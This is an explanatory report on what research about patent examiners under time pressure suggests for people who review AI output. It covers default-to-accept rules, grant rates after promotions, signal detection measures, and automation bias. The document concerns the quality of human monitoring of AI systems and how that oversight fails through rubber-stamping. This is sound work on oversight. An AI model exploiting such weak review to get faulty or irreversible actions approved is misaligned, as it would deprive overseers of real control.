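# AI-assisted reviewers under time pressure: what research on examiners shows about the quality of oversight

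## What does a reviewer decide, and what counts as a mistake?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists largely of review. A person looks at an AI system's output, such as an answer, a software change or a proposed action, and decides whether it goes ahead. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define such oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and they list error detection as one way it can work. They also point out that oversight fails easily, either because people overlook wrong outputs or because they notice them and do not step in.

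Research on people who oversee AI is new, but there is older research on people who check other people's work for a living. Economists have studied one such group, patent examiners, in unusual detail. A reviewer is a person who decides whether a piece of work is accepted, rejected or sent back. Patent examiners are reviewers who decide whether an inventor receives a patent, which is a temporary exclusive right over an invention. The economists' findings are about examiners, so applying them to the oversight of AI requires an argument by analogy, and the analogy is better at some points than at others.

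### How a patent examination runs

A patent application contains a specification, which describes the invention, and claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to own. At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), each application goes to an art unit, a team of eight to fifteen examiners who cover one field of technology, and the team's supervisor assigns it to one of them. The examiner reads the application, works out what the claims cover, and searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that can show an invention is obvious or not new. Applicants usually disclose some prior art themselves, but the examiner looks for more.

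The two most common grounds for rejection, lack of novelty and obviousness, depend on prior art. Other grounds do not, such as when the invention is of a kind that patents do not cover or the description is too thin. A claim lacks novelty if one earlier document contains every element of it. It is obvious if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have arrived at it from what was already known. To show obviousness, the examiner usually has to combine several documents and give a reason for combining them. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, collected 1.4 million US applications that had reached a decision. Examiners had raised a novelty rejection against at least one claim in 56 percent of them and an obviousness rejection, the kind that takes the most time to prepare, in 72 percent.

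*The patent examination process* (Smith, 2024), a training talk at the US office, illustrates both grounds with a claim to a vehicle that has four wheels, a fabric top and a seat. A covered wagon has all of these, so the claim is not new, even though the wagon looks little like the applicant's drawing. A second claim adds a heated steering wheel. The examiner also has a publication about a sport utility vehicle with a heated steering wheel, but nobody would think of fitting one to a wagon, which has no steering wheel and no electric power. The second claim is therefore not obvious if the examiner starts from the wagon, but it is obvious if the examiner starts from a 1957 convertible with a cloth top. The outcome depends on which document the examiner happened to find, and an examiner who stopped searching at the wagon would have no grounds to reject the second claim as obvious.

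The examiner sends the findings to the applicant in a letter called an office action. According to the USPTO's *Responding to Office Actions*, the reply must address every ground of rejection. It is usually due within two or three months, and an applicant who misses the final deadline loses the application. Most replies narrow the claims, argue with the examiner, or do both. The examiner then either allows the claims or issues a "final" rejection, which the applicant can still appeal to a panel of three administrative judges. The applicant can also pay to reopen the examination. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, 68 percent of applications ended in a grant.

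This exchange exposes wrongly rejected claims much better than wrongly allowed ones. An applicant will object if the examiner rejects a sound claim, but has every reason to keep quiet if the examiner allows a bad one, and no one else is party to the correspondence. Outsiders may send in prior art before the grant, and a court may invalidate the patent afterwards, but *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that only 0.1 percent of patents are ever litigated to trial.

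### The default to accept

US patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection must grant the patent. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, spelled out this rule in *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992). Oetiker had applied for a patent on an improved metal hose clamp with a hook. The examiner rejected it as an obvious combination of an earlier Oetiker clamp and a plastic hook-and-eye fastener for clothing, reasoning that garments commonly use hooks. The court reversed the rejection because nothing showed that a person trying to fasten a hose would look to garments for a solution. It held that the examiner must make an initial case, and that if there is none, "without more the applicant is entitled to grant of the patent". One judge added that the applicant also wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

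This kind of rule, which passes work unless the reviewer states a reason against it, is a default to accept. It makes rejecting more work than granting. To reject an application, an examiner has to search, find a document to cite, and write an argument that will stand up to a reply from the applicant's attorney, none of which is needed to grant it. We would expect more wrong grants when anything cuts the search short, and grant rates do rise when examiners have less time.

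Someone who approves an AI system's work seldom operates under such a law. The formal rule may even be the opposite, since an AI agent that needs a person's approval does nothing until the person responds. But the effort is often just as unequal. Approving a code change takes a click, while sending it back takes a comment that names the problem, and a reviewer who has found nothing after ten minutes has little to write. So reviewers probably often accept by default even where no rule requires it. This is an inference from the effort each decision takes, and no study of patent examiners has measured it. An organisation could weaken the default by requiring a written reason for each approval.

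### Why researchers study patent examiners

Comparing strict reviewers with lenient ones is normally difficult, because the two groups may have received different cases. Frakes and Wasserman report that supervisors generally assign applications at random within an art unit, and that the exceptions depend on factors such as an examiner's backlog, which are unrelated to whether the invention deserves a patent. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested this on 2.7 million applications and found that it was not quite true. Examiners specialise in particular technologies even within an art unit (less so in computing), and the more specialised ones grant fewer patents. They found no evidence, though, that supervisors steer the broadest or most important applications to particular examiners. Assignment is therefore closer to random in the importance of applications than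 in their subject matter, and a comparison of two examiners may partly be a comparison of two technologies. Frakes and Wasserman reduce this problem by following the same examiners through their careers.

The office also sets a time budget, the number of hours allotted per case, based on the field and the examiner's pay grade. For applications in artificial intelligence, the budget is 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 of the federal pay scale and 23.4 hours at GS-14. These are expected rather than measured hours, but they are useful to researchers because they change on known occasions.

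Patent decisions can also be checked against a second opinion, because inventors often apply for the same patent in several countries. De Rassenfosse and colleagues collected data on 408,133 inventions that at least two of the offices of the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and China had examined. Of the inventions that went to exactly two offices, 27.7 percent received a patent from one and a refusal from the other. The opinions are not fully independent, since offices share a search report when the applicant uses the international filing route, but few occupations offer repeat judgements on this scale.

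### Two kinds of error and two sources of them

A false acceptance is the approval of work that the reviewer should have rejected, and a false rejection is the reverse. Both definitions require a standard for what the reviewer should have decided. Disagreement between two patent offices doesn't provide that standard, because the offices may have different requirements.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues deal with this by giving each invention an unobserved merit, c, and each office a standard of its own, s. Each decision also carries a random error, e. Leaving aside adjustments for such things as the number of claims, an office grants the patent when

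c − s + e > 0.

A mistake is a decision that would have gone the other way if it had depended on c and s alone, without e. By this measure, 1.2 percent of the US office's grants were mistakes by its own standard. Another 19.2 percent were patents that some other office refused because its standard was higher. In Japan, the strictest of the five, 9.5 percent of grants were mistakes. The share is higher there because more applications fall below a strict standard, which leaves more that can be granted in error.

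I would not lean too hard on the exact figures.

A bad patent does not count as a mistake in the model if every office grants it. The model also assumes that random error is equally large at every office, so it cannot show that one office reads applications more carefully than another.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to make a similar separation for individual reviewers (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, regardless of how strict the reviewer is. The acceptance threshold is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting the work. Instructions, incentives and the trade-off between speed and accuracy can all move the threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same two measures for people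 who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of faulty items the reviewer rejects, F is the share of sound items the reviewer rejects, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, a careful reviewer of 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, might reject 40 of the faulty items and 38 of the 950 sound ones. H is then 0.80 and F is 0.04, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 1.75, or about 2.6. This reviewer could then change either by demanding more evidence before rejecting anything, or by becoming worse at spotting faults while still rejecting the same share of sound work.

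| Reviewer | Items approved | False acceptances | False rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 922 | 10 | 38 | 2.6 |
| More lenient threshold | 942 | 14 | 22 | 2.6 |
| Lower sensitivity | 942 | 30 | 38 | 1.5 |

The approval rate rises from 92.2 to 94.2 percent in both cases, so a manager who watches only that rate can't tell them apart. The lenient reviewer makes four more false acceptances but sixteen fewer false rejections, which is an improvement unless a false acceptance does more than four times as much harm as a false rejection. The less sensitive reviewer accepts twenty more faulty items, with no fall in false rejections.

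The percentage of correct decisions is also a poor guide. The careful reviewer is right about 952 items, but someone who approved all 1,000 without opening them would be right about 950. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which items were faulty. That knowledge can come from a later and better judgement or from seeded errors, known faults placed among real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. But seeded errors measure only H. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all, so a fair test also has to count decisions on sound work.

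### Who did the work, and who helps the reviewer

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer, where an AI system does or assists with the work, from an oversight layer, where a person monitors it and can intervene, possibly with technical support. It matters whether AI is used in the work under review or to support the reviewer.

Most of the long-run evidence on patent examiners comes from the traditional case, in which a person reviews human work without AI help. A person may also review human work with AI help, as when an examiner's search software uses machine learning to rank the prior art. Or a person may review AI output with AI help, as when a programmer reads a code change written by one AI system alongside comments from another. An AI-assisted reviewer is anyone who sees an AI system's search results, evidence, critique or verdict while deciding, whether a person or an AI did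 the work. When an AI did the work, the AI helping the reviewer may have the same blind spots. An examiner with a human applicant and a search engine does not face this problem in the same form.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a fault because the machine did not flag it. It need not make a reviewer less strict overall. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test a model in which people adjust their threshold in each case to favor the machine's verdict. Rubber-stamping means approving without an examination that could have led to a different decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly contrasts meaningful oversight with a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. Leniency drift is a gradual rise in a reviewer's willingness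 to approve work of the same quality. It is hard to measure, mainly because approval rates also rise when the work gets better.

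## What happens when examiners get less time per case?

A US patent examiner gets 10 to 15 percent less time per application with each promotion. This is sensible, since a promoted examiner can probably work faster. According to Frakes and Wasserman, examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application, often including an interview with the applicant's attorney. The schedule has hardly changed since 1976, except that the office added two hours per application in 2010.

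Examiners have complained about the schedule for years. One told consultants the office had hired to review the schedule that there was "not enough time to do a proper job on a case". But people in most jobs would like more time, and the complaints don't show that a lack of time changes examiners' decisions. Researchers can use the promotions to test whether it does.

### Following the same examiner through promotions

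Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner's decisions at different grades. Comparing GS-14 examiners directly with GS-7 examiners would be misleading, because the GS-14s are the people who stayed at the office and did well there, and many of them trained under earlier managers with different ideas about strictness. The researchers obtained staff lists through freedom of information requests and matched about 9,000 examiners to the applications each had decided between 2002 and 2012. The main analysis covers 1.16 million of the 1.4 million applications.

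The statistical model gives each examiner and each calendar year a baseline grant rate, and estimates how far an examiner's grant rate moves from these baselines at each grade. The examiner's baseline accounts for permanent traits, such as a generous temperament, and the year's baseline accounts for office-wide policy changes, so neither is counted as an effect of promotion. Examiners also reach the same grade after different numbers of years, so the model can separate the effect of a promotion from the passage of time. This works best from GS-12 upwards, because only 16 percent of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year.

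The comparison would still be misleading if senior examiners received better applications. Frakes and Wasserman therefore checked two features of applications that examiners can't influence: whether the applicant had already filed in Europe or Japan, and whether the applicant was a large organisation. From GS-11 upwards, the share of applications with each feature didn't change much when examiners were promoted.

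The table shows the hours and the estimated change in the grant rate, in percentage points. The last column also adjusts for the examiner's years of experience.

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | The same, allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
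| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

When examiners' time per case falls by about half, the grant rate, which averages 68 percent overall, rises by 10 to 19 percentage points. These figures come from the revised manuscript of Frakes and Wasserman's 2017 article. Their 2014 draft gave nearly the same range, 9 to 19 points. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how the model treats experience, and the lower end seems safer to apply to other kinds of review.

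Two other patterns make time a plausible cause. The grant rate jumps at a promotion and then drifts down the longer an examiner stays at the new grade, so the jump does not simply continue an earlier trend. Grant rates also do not climb after pay rises within a grade, which do not change the examiner's time per case. The increase with grade appears in all 37 fields of technology that Frakes and Wasserman examined, though in a few of them, including drugs, grant rates dip after the first promotion before they rise.

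They also estimate that if every examiner had as much time per case as a GS-7, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. They extrapolate from individual promotions to a change across the whole office, and they don't account for how applicants might respond, such as by writing narrower claims or arguing for longer.

### Which work gets cut

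If examiners are short of time, they should cut back most on the rejections that take longest to prepare, which for patents are obviousness rejections. Obviousness made up 45 percent of the grounds for rejecting claims on average. Its share was 5 percentage points lower at pay grade GS-14 than at GS-7, and controlling for experience made little difference.

The evidence on searching is weaker. Each patent lists the prior art cited by the applicant and the examiner, and Frakes and Wasserman use the examiner's share of that list as a rough sign of how hard the examiner looked. The share averages 55 percent, and it falls by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 after allowing for experience. But it would also fall if applicants cited more documents while examiners searched as hard as before. The measure also covers only applications that ended in a patent, and promotion changes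 which applications are granted.

Frakes and Wasserman argue that rushed examiners grant more applications, rather than writing vague rejections, because even a vague rejection takes longer to write than a notice of allowance. The applicant also replies to a weak rejection or appeals it, and the examiner then has to spend more time on the case. Because the default is to accept, granting is the only quick way to finish an application.

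Reviewers of AI output probably face a similar difference between faults that are quick to find and faults that take much longer. A programmer can see at a glance that a code change fails its tests, but may need an hour to work out that it is dangerous only in combination with another part of the system. If the analogy holds, cutting that hour to ten minutes would eliminate many of the rejections based on slow-to-find faults but almost none of the others. A manager who counted rejections might see only a modest change. Nobody has shown this with examiners' data, which come from reviews lasting many hours, and the pattern could be different when the whole review takes a few minutes.

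### Are the extra patents mistakes?

A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean a higher error rate. GS-7 examiners, who have plenty of time but little experience, may reject too many applications, and the extra grants at higher grades may go to applications that they would have wrongly rejected. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average, and they use the quality of the resulting patents to support this assumption. They cannot identify which patents an examiner would have refused with more time, but if those patents are worse than the rest, the average quality of the examiner's grants should fall after a promotion.

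The 2014 draft by Frakes and Wasserman measured patent quality by renewals and by citations from later patents. Owners must pay fees to keep a US patent in force, and they tend to let worthless patents lapse. Owners were 21 percentage points less likely to renew a patent at four years if the examiner had granted it at GS-14 rather than GS-7, and 42 points less likely at eight years. The citation results are less clear, because citations rose up to GS-11 before falling and were not significantly lower at GS-14 than at GS-7.

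The 42-point fall in the renewal rate is too large for the extra patents that GS-14 examiners grant to be the only cause. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that a GS-7 examiner grants about 54 percent of applications and a GS-14 examiner about 73 percent, so the extra patents are roughly a quarter of what the GS-14 grants. Even if all of them lapsed and all the others stayed in force, the renewal rate could fall by only about 26 points. Something else must contribute, perhaps differences between the years in which the office granted the patents. Renewal also reflects commercial value more than legal validity, since a valid patent on an unwanted product is not worth the fee.

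The revised manuscript uses a better measure, which is whether the European and Japanese patent offices also allowed the invention. Both offices spend more on each application than the US office does. Of 172,103 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, 44 percent covered inventions that both foreign offices allowed. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7.

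The average drop is small, but a minority of patents must account for all of it. If the extra patents make up 15 to 26 percent of a GS-14 examiner's grants (the range given by the two columns of estimates in the table), they must be 27 to 48 percentage points less likely than the others to pass both foreign offices. Between almost none and a quarter of them would have passed, compared with about half of the patents granted at GS-7. This calculation is rough and assumes that grant rates rose as much for inventions with foreign applications as for the rest, but it suggests that the extra patents are considerably weaker than the ordinary ones.

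Weaker patents may still be correct grants under US law, though. Frakes and Wasserman treat the three offices' legal standards as similar, but de Rassenfosse and colleagues attribute most US grants that fail elsewhere to a stricter standard abroad and very few to error. A constant difference in standards cannot on its own explain why agreement falls after a promotion. But if an examiner becomes more generous, they will grant patents on more borderline inventions, and stricter offices will refuse many of those even where US law allows them.

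The results also don't show whether examiners lose sensitivity, because they search less and miss prior art, or lower their acceptance threshold. Either change would raise the grant rate and lower the average quality of granted patents. Foreign offices' decisions on the inventions that the examiner refuses would help distinguish the two. If only the threshold moved, the refused group would contain just the clearest failures, and foreign offices would allow fewer of them than before. If sensitivity fell, good inventions would be more common among the refusals. Neither of Frakes and Wasserman's studies reports this comparison. The distinction matters for anyone managing reviewers, because instructions and incentives can raise the threshold again, while lost sensitivity calls for more time or better tools.

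### Less time or less supervision?

Promotion reduces how much an examiner's work is reviewed, as well as the hours allowed per case. Up to GS-13, a colleague with full signing authority has to review an examiner's decisions. An examiner who receives partial authority at GS-13 can send out first office actions alone, and at GS-14 the examiner needs no one else's signature. Some of the rise in grants could come from examiners who take less care because no one is checking their work.

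Frakes and Wasserman reply that the grant rate also rises at promotions that leave formal supervision unchanged. By a rough split of the table's figures, promotions before the supervision rules change account for 14.8 points of the 18.6-point rise between GS-7 and GS-14, or 6.6 of 10.3 points after allowing for experience. Time is therefore unlikely to be a minor factor, unless supervisors also relax informally at the lower grades, which Frakes and Wasserman accept is possible.

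They have two further arguments against informal relaxation. Examiners who were coasting would have no reason to cut back on obviousness in particular. And because grant rates fall during an examiner's years at a grade, supervisors would have to relax as soon as a promotion took effect and then gradually tighten up again. A simpler explanation is that examiners learn to manage with the shorter hours.

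The second argument is good, but the strength of the first depends on which version of the paper you read. In the 2014 draft, novelty rejections also decline at some point in an examiner's career, though less consistently than obviousness rejections. In the revised manuscript, they only level off. Coasting might well produce the draft's pattern, because an examiner who wants an easy week would also drop the hardest task first.

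The effect of having less time is also hard to isolate. Early promotions don't change formal supervision, but examiners pass through those grades so quickly that the effect of promotion is hard to separate from that of experience. Later promotions are easier to separate from experience, but two of them loosen supervision. The promotion from GS-12 to GS-13 comes closest to avoiding both problems. In the artificial intelligence field, it cuts the hours per case by 13 percent and the grant rate rises by 3.3 percentage points, or 1.7 after accounting for experience, which is a real effect but much smaller than the headline figure.

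### The drug patents

A second study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), tests the time explanation on a narrower group of patents, secondary drug patents. A drug company first patents the active ingredient, and later it usually patents other features, such as the dosage or a slow-release capsule. These secondary patents expire later, so they can keep cheaper generic copies off the market for longer.

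Time pressure should affect the two kinds of application differently. Examiners can search directly for an active ingredient's chemical structure, and the law has fairly clear rules on when one compound is too similar to another. To reject a slow-release capsule, an examiner has to search more widely for documents that would have led a chemist to make that change to that drug, and then judge whether the step was inventive. If a shortage of time causes bad grants, promotions should increase them more among secondary patents than among patents on active ingredients.

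The data cover 3,313 secondary patents and 791 active-ingredient patents on drugs that the US regulator had approved. More than 86 percent of them have a counterpart at the European Patent Office, so Frakes and Wasserman could check whether Europe allowed the same invention. It allowed 84 percent of the secondary patents and 93 percent of the active-ingredient patents. Unlike in their earlier work, they also knew the exact day of each promotion, which let them compare the patents an examiner granted in the year before a promotion with those from the year after.

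For secondary patents, agreement with Europe fell by 9.7 percentage points after a promotion (standard error 2.1). For active ingredients it fell by 2.3 points, which is not clearly different from zero. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant, although the active-ingredient estimate rests on only 162 observations. In the journal version, Frakes and Wasserman (2023) still conclude that the hours examiners now get lead them to issue low-quality secondary patents.

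Agreement was roughly flat during the year before the promotion. It dropped straight afterwards, stayed low for several quarters, and then rose gradually towards its old level by the end of the first year after the promotion. Perhaps examiners need most of a year to adapt to having less time per case, or perhaps they take extra care while they are hoping for promotion and relax for a while once they have it.

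Frakes and Wasserman consider the second possibility and find little relation between how quickly examiners are promoted and how often the European Patent Office agrees with their decisions to grant patents. If careful work does little for promotion, examiners have little reason to make a show of it. This weakens the case for that possibility but doesn't rule it out, because examiners act on what they believe will win a promotion, and they may overestimate how much quality counts.

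The recovery also makes the long-run harm from shorter hours harder to estimate. In a separate comparison of examiners at different grades, agreement was about 10 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-11. That is about the same as the short-run drop after a single promotion, even though examiners' hours are cut three or four times between those grades. Examiners seem to regain most, but not all, of the lost quality after each cut.

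### When someone else has done the search

If the problem is that examiners lack time to search, someone else's search should help. The European office issues a search report listing the prior art its examiner found. When the European examination runs ahead of the American one, the US examiner may be able to read that report before deciding. In those cases, the study finds that promotion has a weaker effect on agreement with the European office.

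This is the closest either study comes to an AI-assisted reviewer, because the examiner receives evidence that someone else has compiled. The result gives some support to the idea that good search results can make up for lost hours. But the data show only that a report might have been available, not that the examiner opened it. More seriously, the study measures quality by agreement with Europe, so an examiner who copies the European findings will score well whether or not those findings are right. The result is therefore equally consistent with examiners using the report to judge better and with examiners following it instead of judging for themselves.

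Anyone who evaluates AI-assisted reviewers faces the same problem. If the standard for a correct decision comes from the AI system that advised the reviewer, or from one trained on similar data, reviewers who rely more on the advice will appear more accurate. The standard needs to come from an independent source.

### Two extra hours in 2010

All the evidence so far comes from promotions or comparisons between grades. In February 2010, the office gave every examiner two more hours per application, regardless of grade or field, which made it possible to test the effect of time without a promotion. After the change, European examiners agreed with more of the secondary drug patents that US examiners granted. Agreement had not been rising beforehand, and active-ingredient patents showed no effect. This difference between the two kinds of patent is what a shortage of time would produce, and neither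 looser supervision nor reduced effort after a promotion can explain it.

The study's weakness is that all examiners received the extra hours at once, so it has no comparison group. Any other reform that year could have contributed. The appendix to the earlier study by Frakes and Wasserman mentions that in 2010 the office also changed how examiners earn credit for their work and revised its plan for appraising them. It is not clear why either change would improve the examination of secondary patents but not of active-ingredient patents, unless better incentives also matter most where the work is hardest.

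Together, the reform and the promotion results are fairly convincing evidence that time is part of the cause, but how large a part is still uncertain. Some examiners may work unpaid evenings to keep up. If they do, a cut in the hours they actually work could have a larger effect than an equal cut in their allotted time.

### Is more time worth its cost?

If each case takes a hours at a cost of h dollars an hour, an office with a fixed budget R can decide at most R/(ah) cases, so raising the hours per case by half means deciding a third fewer cases. Inventors would wait longer for an answer, and companies find it harder to license or invest in an invention whose legal status is unsettled. Frakes and Wasserman point out that a backlog is much easier to see than poor quality, so an office may give the backlog too much weight when it sets the hours.

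The law professor Mark Lemley made the best-known argument against longer examination in 2001. He accepted that examiners make mistakes, but called the patent office "rationally ignorant". Few patents ever make money or reach a court, he argued, so it is cheaper to let examiners work quickly and have the courts look closely at the few that turn out to matter. In his calculation, extra examination cost more than it saved, though he had to guess some of the quantities.

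Frakes and Wasserman have responded with several calculations of their own. In the first, giving all examiners GS-7 hours costs $129 million a year in salaries and saves $161 million in later litigation. The savings estimate is deliberately low because it counts only defendants' costs and assumes small cases that end before trial. However, the cost estimate leaves out hiring, training and housing the extra staff. The estimate of avoided lawsuits also comes from a model that lacks a separate baseline for each examiner, the feature that makes the grant-rate results persuasive.

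*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), a direct reply to Lemley, considers doubling examination time for everyone. Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, puts the cost at $660 million a year and the savings at more than $900 million. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), nearly $572 million of the savings would come from litigation, based on an estimated 44 percent fall in the number of patents that owners assert in court. That is less than the cost, so the paper's argument also depends on the other savings. IPWatchdog also reports that a critic, Quinn, objected by asking about patent litigation abroad.

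The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy programme, presented a proposal by the two authors to give examiners more hours, particularly at the higher pay grades. The proposal would also raise examination fees, drop the fee the office charges when it issues a patent, and limit repeat applications.

The drug study allows a fuller calculation because the effects of a bad drug patent can be traced through to the price of the medicine. Giving examiners 50 percent more time on the roughly 23,400 secondary drug applications a year would cost about $20 million. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would prevent 35 percent of the later lawsuits over such patents and save $32.2 million in legal costs. The 95 percent interval for these savings is wide, from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, and at the lower end the legal savings alone would not cover the cost of the extra time.

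The bigger sums concern generic drugs. The extra time would make a drug application an estimated 12.8 percentage points less likely to end in a patent. Some of those patents would have been the last barrier to a generic copy, so each year of more careful examination would bring generics to market earlier, by a total of 16.9 years across all the affected drugs. Frakes and Wasserman value the gain to consumers at $3.9 billion in today's money.

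Most of that gain comes at the manufacturers' expense, because patients and insurers would otherwise have paid them the money. The benefit from additional people getting the drug is much smaller, about $90 million. That still exceeds the $20 million cost, but the conclusion now depends heavily on how manufacturers respond. If they expect to earn less, they may develop fewer new drugs. Estimates suggest the reform could prevent anywhere from 0.15 to 1.1 new drugs a year. At the higher estimate, the lost innovation would cancel the consumers' gain if a typical lost drug were worth $3.5 billion to society after research costs. At that same estimate, if only the $90 million counts as a gain, a value of about $80 million per drug would be enough.

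Frakes and Wasserman leave this question open. Gupta (2024) later found that longer monopolies on drugs lead to only minimal increases in new drug development, which gives some reason to expect a small loss. That makes more examination time look like better value for drugs, but nobody has yet traced the effects for other technologies.

The drug data also show that courts catch much of what examiners miss, which is the job Lemley assigns them. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that litigation would have brought about 68 percent of the earlier patent expiry anyway, so a calculation that ignored the courts would overstate the value of extra time about threefold. But courts should perform best on drugs, because the patents can be very valuable and generic companies have strong reasons to challenge them. In the drug study, 39 percent of secondary patents were litigated, compared with fewer than 1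 percent of patents in the first study's wider sample. Even with drugs, about a third of the delay would have gone uncorrected, often because the two companies settled.

Lemley's reasoning could also apply to AI output. Most of what an AI system produces matters little, so an organisation could reasonably skim nearly all of it and save careful review for the few items that people come to rely on. But this works only if someone later has the means and a motive to find the faults, and if the faults do no harm before then. A faulty paragraph in an internal report meets those conditions if a colleague will check it before publication, but an AI agent's request to delete a database does not, because a later review can't prevent the deletion.

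## Do reviewers become more lenient over time?

Longer-serving examiners at the US patent office grant a larger share of applications. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, grouped nearly 10,000 applications from January 2001 by the examiner's length of service and recorded their outcomes as of June 2008. The newest examiners, with no more than a year of service, granted about 66 percent. Compared with the newest examiners in the same art unit, the grant rate was 5.7 percentage points higher for those with two to four years of service, 11.0 points higher at five to seven years, and 11.2 points higher at eight years or more.

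The senior examiners also seemed to do less work on each application. The newest examiners added about 6.5 earlier patents to the prior art listed on each patent they granted, and the most senior added 1.7 fewer. The newest granted 10.5 percent of their patents without raising a rejection, and the most senior did so at a rate 13 percentage points higher. An examiner who grants a patent without a rejection has not negotiated with the applicant, so it is hard to argue that senior examiners are simply faster at finding the patentable part of an application and persuading the applicant to narrow the claims.

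Lemley and Sampat compared different people at one moment, so leniency drift is only one possible explanation for these figures. Senior examiners also have less time per case, and the stricter examiners may have left. In other kinds of review, faults may also have become rarer, which raises the approval rate and changes how reviewers behave.

### Which extra patents do senior examiners grant?

Unlike Frakes and Wasserman's promotion studies, Lemley and Sampat compare European and American decisions on inventions the US examiner refused as well as those the examiner granted. Among applications that Europe allowed, the newest US examiners granted about 89 percent and the most senior granted only 3 percentage points more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 869 applications that Europe rejected, the newest examiners granted about 54 percent. The rate was 17 points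 higher than that for examiners with five to seven years of service and 12 points higher for the most senior.

If we treat the European decision as correct, we can use these figures to test roughly whether senior examiners have lower sensitivity or a more lenient threshold. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat it as correct, since critics accuse the European office of laxity too. The newest examiners refused 46 percent of the applications that Europe rejected and 11 percent of those it allowed, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. The most senior refused 35 and 8 percent, for a d′ of 1.0, so their extra grants seem to result mostly from a more lenient threshold. For examiners with five to seven years of experience, d′ is only 0.7, which suggests lower sensitivity, but that group handled about a tenth of the applications and the margins of error are wide.

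Court rulings don't suggest that senior examiners grant weaker patents. *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, 2003) studied 182 patents whose validity the Federal Circuit had ruled on. It found no evidence that an examiner's experience or workload affected the chance that the court would strike the patent down. However, the sample is small, and patents litigated as far as an appeals court are unusual.

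### The same examiners over their careers

Frakes and Wasserman get a different result because their data follow each examiner for up to ten years. The table, from their 2014 draft, shows how an examiner's grant rate changes with length of service when pay grade, and therefore the time budget, stays the same.

| Years at the office | Change in grant rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | – |
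| 2–3 | +7.6 |
| 4–5 | +8.1 |
| 6–7 | +7.3 |
| 8–9 | +5.7 |
| 10–11 | +4.5 |
| 12–13 | +2.7 |
| 14 or more | +0.1 |

Examiners become more generous in their first few years, then gradually stricter again. Lemley and Sampat also found the early increase in generosity, which may mean that new examiners reject too much at first. The two studies' findings differ after about the fifth year.

The decline in grant rates after each promotion fits the same pattern. By the fifth or sixth year at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate has dropped by 2 points, and from the ninth year it is about 7 points below where it started. A growing share of the examiner's rejections are for obviousness. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners learn to build better rejections, and that each promotion interrupts this learning by giving them less time.

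This is nearly the opposite of becoming more lenient over time. The evidence is best for GS-14, because more than a fifth of examiners stay at that grade for at least eight years. Few stay that long at GS-12 or GS-13, and those who do may be unusual.

### Why the snapshot shows a steady rise

The two studies disagree because they make different comparisons, not because they used different data. In Frakes and Wasserman's online appendix, the steady rise reappears when they compare examiners with one another, as Lemley and Sampat did. It becomes a rise and fall when they give each examiner a separate baseline, even without adjusting for grade. So at least part of the steady rise seems to occur because examiners with long service were more generous all along.

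Differences between examiners are large. Lemley and Sampat found that the art unit explains about 18 percent of the variation in how many earlier patents an examiner cites, and adding the examiner's identity raises this to 53 percent (both figures adjust for the number of variables). *Patent Examiner Statistics* from Patent Bots, a commercial service for patent attorneys, puts the average three-year grant rate at 77 percent, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Some of that spread reflects differences between technologies.

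Departures of strict examiners don't look like the main reason that experienced examiners grant more often. Lemley and Sampat checked this using staff directories. About a fifth of their examiners had left by the end of 2006, but the leavers' grant rate was within one percentage point of everyone else's at the same level of experience. The leavers were also 5 percentage points more likely to grant without any rejection. Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate still rose steadily with experience after they adjusted for whether an examiner stayed at least five or ten years. However, these checks compare leavers and stayers only on average.

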